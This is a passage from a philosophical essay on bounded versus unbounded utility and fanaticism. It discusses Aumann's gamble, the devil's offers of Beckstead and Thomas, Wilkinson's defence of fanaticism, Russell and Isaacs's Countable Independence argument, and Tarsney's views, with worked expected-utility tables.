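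The height of the ceiling determines when this happens. If a chocolate bar is worth a millionth of a long life, the bounded function in the table recommends the chocolate once N reaches about 8 quadrillion years. A function of the same shape with a ceiling of 10¹⁰⁰ recommends it once N reaches about 8 × 10²⁰⁷ years. A higher ceiling postpones McGee's problem but permits more of the gambles that Aumann found unreasonable. I give Aumann's case somewhat more weight, because his gambler throws away an ordinary life, while it is hard to have a reliable opinion about the difference between 8 quadrillion years and 800 quadrillion.

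## Bounded utility in the debates on fanaticism and infinite gambles

Philosophers now discuss gambles like Aumann's under the heading of fanaticism, the thesis that for any sure good and any positive probability, however small, some outcome is so good that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good. Most of the recent interest comes from ethics, where a donor may have to choose between saving some lives now and slightly reducing the risk of human extinction. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, a short Cambridge University Press book on such choices, cites page 444 of Aumann's reply as an example of a recurring worry in arguments over bounded utility.

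An expected utility maximiser is fanatical about gains exactly when their utility has no upper bound. The argument is the one for Aumann's gamble, with any sure good in place of the long life. Likewise, fanaticism about losses is equivalent to having no lower bound.

### Goodness and utility

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, distinguishes two ways of rejecting the thesis. We could hold that the value of outcomes has a limit, so that beyond some point extra happy lives add almost no value. Or we could agree that a trillion happy lives are a thousand times as good as a billion, and limit only the utility function that guides choices under risk.

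Aumann's argument supports a limit only on the utility that guides choice, because a person can think every year equally good and still refuse the gamble, as with the days in Heaven. Russell adds that distinguishing this utility from the goodness of outcomes makes sense only if we can measure that goodness without looking at choices between gambles, and some theories give us no way to do this.

A limit on choice alone doesn't require us to say that the trillionth happy life matters less than the first. But we then have to explain why a decision-maker who agrees that one outcome is vastly better than another should refuse to take even a slight extra risk to get it.

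### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas (2020) illustrate this difficulty in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

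Every trade looks favourable, but after 50,000 of them your ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die at once. The table compares someone who maximises expected years of life with someone whose utility is 1 − e^(−years/100), which never reaches 1.

| Trades accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works | Expected years | Expected utility, 1 − e^(−years/100) |
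|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 0.99696 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 9,960 | 0.99601 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | about 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

The person who maximises expected years never stops trading, while the person with bounded utility stops after three trades, refusing to trade 1,000 years for 10,000. No larger prize would change this, because a certain 1,000 years already has a utility of 0.99995. Even an endless life could add only 0.00005, too little to make up for a 0.1% smaller chance.

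Stopping somewhere is clearly sensible. The online essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out that the devil's victim could have had ten billion years with a probability above 0.99. But wherever we stop, we turn down ten times as many years to avoid a tiny increase in risk. If we think a large enough prize always justifies such an increase, and our preferences are transitive, we end up preferring a minute chance of an immense prize to the original sure year. Beckstead and Thomas call refusing these small risks "timidity", and bounded utility always leads to it eventually.

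A defender of the ceiling might reply that people would get bored after 1,000 years, but that is much less convincing when the prizes are other people's lives. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of success and saves 1,000 lives if it succeeds. We can change it to save 10,000 instead, except that one success in a hundred will save only 999. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, a success saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives 99 times in a hundred and otherwise none. If 1,000 lives are so close to the ceiling that no number of lives would justify a 1% cut in the chance of success, we must reject at least one of these changes, even though each multiplies the lives saved by ten in 99% of successes and saves only one fewer in the rest.

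A floor on utility has even less attractive results. In one gamble, a coin landing heads makes 10¹⁰ people suffer for a year, and tails gives one person an enjoyable day. In a second gamble, heads makes 10⁸⁰ people suffer for a year, and tails gives that person two enjoyable days. If the utility of 10¹⁰ people suffering is close enough to the floor, the second enjoyable day matters more than all the additional suffering, and the theory implies that we should choose the second gamble. Aumann's gamble supports only a ceiling, so someone could accept his argument and reject the floor.

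### Wilkinson and the ancient Indus Valley

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) is the fullest defence of fanaticism. It starts with a donor who can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly prevent one death, or on speculative physics research with a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems absurd, but argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse and that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, for example, people were no less willing to convict a defendant on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 than with one of one in a million.

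Wilkinson's strongest argument starts from the principle that lives we can't affect should make no difference to which of our present options is better. It shouldn't matter, for example, whether a million people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Suppose that someone rejects fanaticism and so does not prefer some risky option to a safe one, although the risky option has the higher expected value. By the principle, they should not prefer it no matter what happened in the distant past.

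But we are very uncertain about how good or bad life was in the ancient Indus Valley. If this uncertainty is spread widely enough, any gain raises the probability of reaching a given total of value roughly in proportion to the size of the gain. The risky option can then be at least as likely as the safe one to reach each possible total, and more likely to reach some. This is called stochastic dominance, and nearly all decision theorists agree that an option that dominates another in this way is better. Opponents of fanaticism must therefore prefer the risky option now, while knowing that they would lose this preference whatever archaeologists discovered.

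Bounded utility avoids this reversal, but only by letting lives in the distant past affect our choices. Suppose the utility function is n/(n + 1,000), where n is the total number of happy lives in history, and we can create either 1,000 happy lives for certain or 3,000 with a 50% chance. If there are no other lives, the sure option has the higher expected utility, 0.5 against 0.375. If a million happy lives have already been lived, the gamble is slightly better, because the function is almost a straight line over such a small range.

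This is a serious objection to bounded utility as a guide to ethics, but it is weaker against Aumann's argument about a person's own life. It isn't obviously absurd for someone who has already had 80 good years to take different risks from someone who has had 20. Beckstead and Thomas allow that the objection may have less force in personal cases.

### Better for no one

The philosopher Petra Kosonen, who wrote the 2022 Oxford dissertation *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, raised another difficulty for bounded utility in ethics. If we add up everyone's welfare and apply a bounded utility function to the total, we may choose an option that is better for no one and worse for some.

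Suppose that 100 people are about to die and we can give them more years of happy life. With the first treatment, a fair coin decides whether all of them live ten more years or all die now. With the second, half of them live nine more years if the coin lands heads, and the other half live nine more years if it lands tails. Everyone should prefer the first treatment, which offers them an even chance of ten years rather than nine. But the first treatment produces either 1,000 years in total or none, while the second always produces 450. If we apply the function from the devil's table to the total, the expected utilities are about 0.50 and 0.99, so we would choose the second treatment even though it gives every patient a worse prospect.

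The example works because the utility function is curved, so an unbounded function such as the square root gives the same result. But a bounded function has to curve somewhere, so it can't avoid cases of this kind.

We can still defend the choice, since the treatment with nine years guarantees that half the patients survive. Tarsney gives a case in which a similar concern seems reasonable. Earth will be destroyed in 50 years, and we can build only one of two spacecraft to save a few people. One will work only if the universe is full of other civilisations, and the other only if we are alone. These possibilities are equally likely, and no individual's chances depend on which craft we build. Tarsney thinks that we may reasonably choose the craft that works if we are alone, even at some extra cost, to avoid leaving the universe empty. If so, we may care about how people's fates combine as well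 as about each person's chances. That makes Kosonen's result less damaging, although it is still uncomfortable to tell 100 patients that we have chosen what each of them would reject.

### Lin's useless journey

Wilkinson's argument also has an internal problem. It assumes that if one option is not better than another given each possible answer to some question, it is not better before we know the answer. Russell proves that this assumption and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. If fanaticism is true, some St. Petersburg game is better than each of its own prizes. If two such games are independent and one has slightly better prizes, that game is better by stochastic dominance. But once we learn which prize it has produced, the other game is better, whatever the prize is, which contradicts the assumption. Wilkinson could restrict the assumption to questions with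 finitely many answers, but would then need to explain why the reasoning behind it does not extend to questions with infinitely many.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, use the same pattern to argue against unbounded utility. Their character Lin values every dollar equally and has a ticket, A, for a St. Petersburg game. Someone across town offers her $100 plus ticket B, for an identical game with a different coin, in exchange for A. Lin pays $50 to travel there and learns on arrival that B has won $16. Ticket A is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses to exchange it for $116 and goes home. She would have refused whatever B had won, so her plan was certain to leave her $50 worse off than staying at home.

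Lin could try to avoid this by predicting her own choices, but a different offer then causes trouble. Suppose the owner of B will visit her, tell her how much A has won and let her exchange A for B if she pays $100. She knows she would accept after hearing about any finite prize. Before she hears, the exchange looks like a waste of $100, so she would pay $50 to prevent the visit. She would be paying to avoid free information, although she could listen and keep her ticket.

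Lin violates a principle called Countable Independence. It concerns two infinite lists of gambles, where each gamble on the first list is at least as good as the corresponding one on the second. If we use the same probabilities to pick a gamble from each list, the first mixture must be at least as good as the second, and strictly better if some gamble with a positive probability of being picked is strictly better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom leads to the same requirement for finite lists. Russell and Isaacs argue that two of the best reasons for accepting the finite version are that people who follow it avoid self-defeating plans and never have reason to turn down free information. These reasons don't seem to depend on how many possible answers a question has, and even a glance out of the window answers a question with infinitely many.

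This differs from earlier arguments for bounded utility, which Russell and Isaacs mostly reject. They mention Aumann only in a note, as someone whom others cite for the claim that bounded utility is psychologically realistic. They reply that a theory of rationality must also cover people with unusual psychology. That doesn't answer Aumann's main argument, which is about what is reasonable. But they also distrust intuitions about tiny chances of huge rewards, and this objection applies to Aumann because his case depends on such an intuition. Their distrust rests partly on an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000.

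Their conclusion is also slightly weaker than his. Countable Independence rules out any endless series of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. It still allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another, but not an endless series of such improvements. It requires ordinary upper and lower bounds on utility only if preferences also satisfy continuity.

Russell and Isaacs are not sure they believe the principle. They quote an example about Methuselah, who says he would give up a dollar for any positive chance, however small, of living enough extra years. His preferences seem sensible, but they require unbounded utility. They also commit him to Aumann's gamble, since someone with unbounded utility who will risk a dollar on these terms must also risk a long life on the same terms for a large enough prize. Our reaction seems to depend on whether the stake is a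 dollar or a life, but under expected utility theory that difference can't matter here.

A defender of unbounded utility can also refuse to rank St. Petersburg games, or say that no rational plan can be safe against every infinite choice. The problems Lin describes arise only in games with infinitely many prizes, while Aumann's gamble has two outcomes. Russell and Isaacs therefore rely less than Aumann does on our reactions to long shots, but more on the assumption that a rational agent must be able to handle infinite games.

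### Small changes to even chances

Bounded utility may not prevent the behaviour that makes fanaticism seem unreasonable. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real choices rarely offer a tiny chance of something wonderful and otherwise nothing. For example, a voter's candidate usually already has a fair chance of winning, which one vote increases very slightly. An agent with bounded utility can still give such small changes enormous weight.

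Let v be the value of the future measured in good lives, with negative numbers for futures that are bad overall, and let utility be v/(|v| + 1,000,000), which always lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the future has an even chance of being worth 10²⁰ or −10²⁰. Both futures have utilities very close to a bound, so saving 1,000 lives adds only about 10⁻³¹ to expected utility. Shifting a probability of 10⁻³¹ from the bad future to the good one adds twice as much. An agent with this utility function should therefore let 1,000 people die to make that shift in probability.

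Someone who maximised the expected number of good lives would save the 1,000 people unless the change in probability was at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. In this case, the bounded agent will gamble on a much smaller change in probability than the unbounded one. Yet the bounded agent would never give up 1,000 sure lives for a one-in-10³¹ chance of any prize if losing meant an outcome worth 0.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a related case. The people of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors also lived well, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the accepted history is true, the world's total value is already near its upper bound, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real, may therefore have the higher expected utility.

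Tarsney shows that if every outcome could be better, a theory that always prefers a large enough sure improvement to a small enough change in probability leads to circular preferences. Suppose a theory always prefers 20 extra happy years for certain to a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of a better outcome. Suppose also that there are a million equally likely cases, each giving a person 20 million happy years. The theory counts it as an improvement to add 20 years in every case but take away 20 million in the first, and then to do the same for each of the other cases in turn. After a million such improvements, every case has gained 20 million years and lost 20 million, which leaves the person back at the start. Ordinary bounded utility never produces circular preferences, so it must sometimes prefer the tiny change in probability to the sure improvement.

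Tarsney's 2026 book concludes that rational people may maximise any bounded utility function that gives better outcomes higher utility. They may also have incomplete preferences, which leave open how far they would go in accepting long shots. The book rules out fanaticism without limit, because St. Petersburg games would then lead people into plans as bad as Lin's. It also rules out always putting the sure improvement first, because that leads to the circle.

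On this view Aumann was right that unbounded utility is irrational, but his gambler may still be rational. The bound can be as high as the gambler likes, so it is permissible to give up a long life for a one-in-a-million chance of an immense one. Tarsney also argues, much as Wilkinson does, that people with bounded utility should usually follow expected value when they are trying to do good for others. We know so little about the total welfare of past people and animals that the option with the higher expected value often stochastically dominates its rivals. This argument works only if the value of the world is the sum of the value of every life in it, and it fails when the probabilities are small enough relative to what must be given up. For example, maximizing expected value might require a person to wear full protective equipment to work every day in case they are carrying an undetected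 germ that could end humanity, but Tarsney holds that a person with bounded utility may reasonably not wear it.
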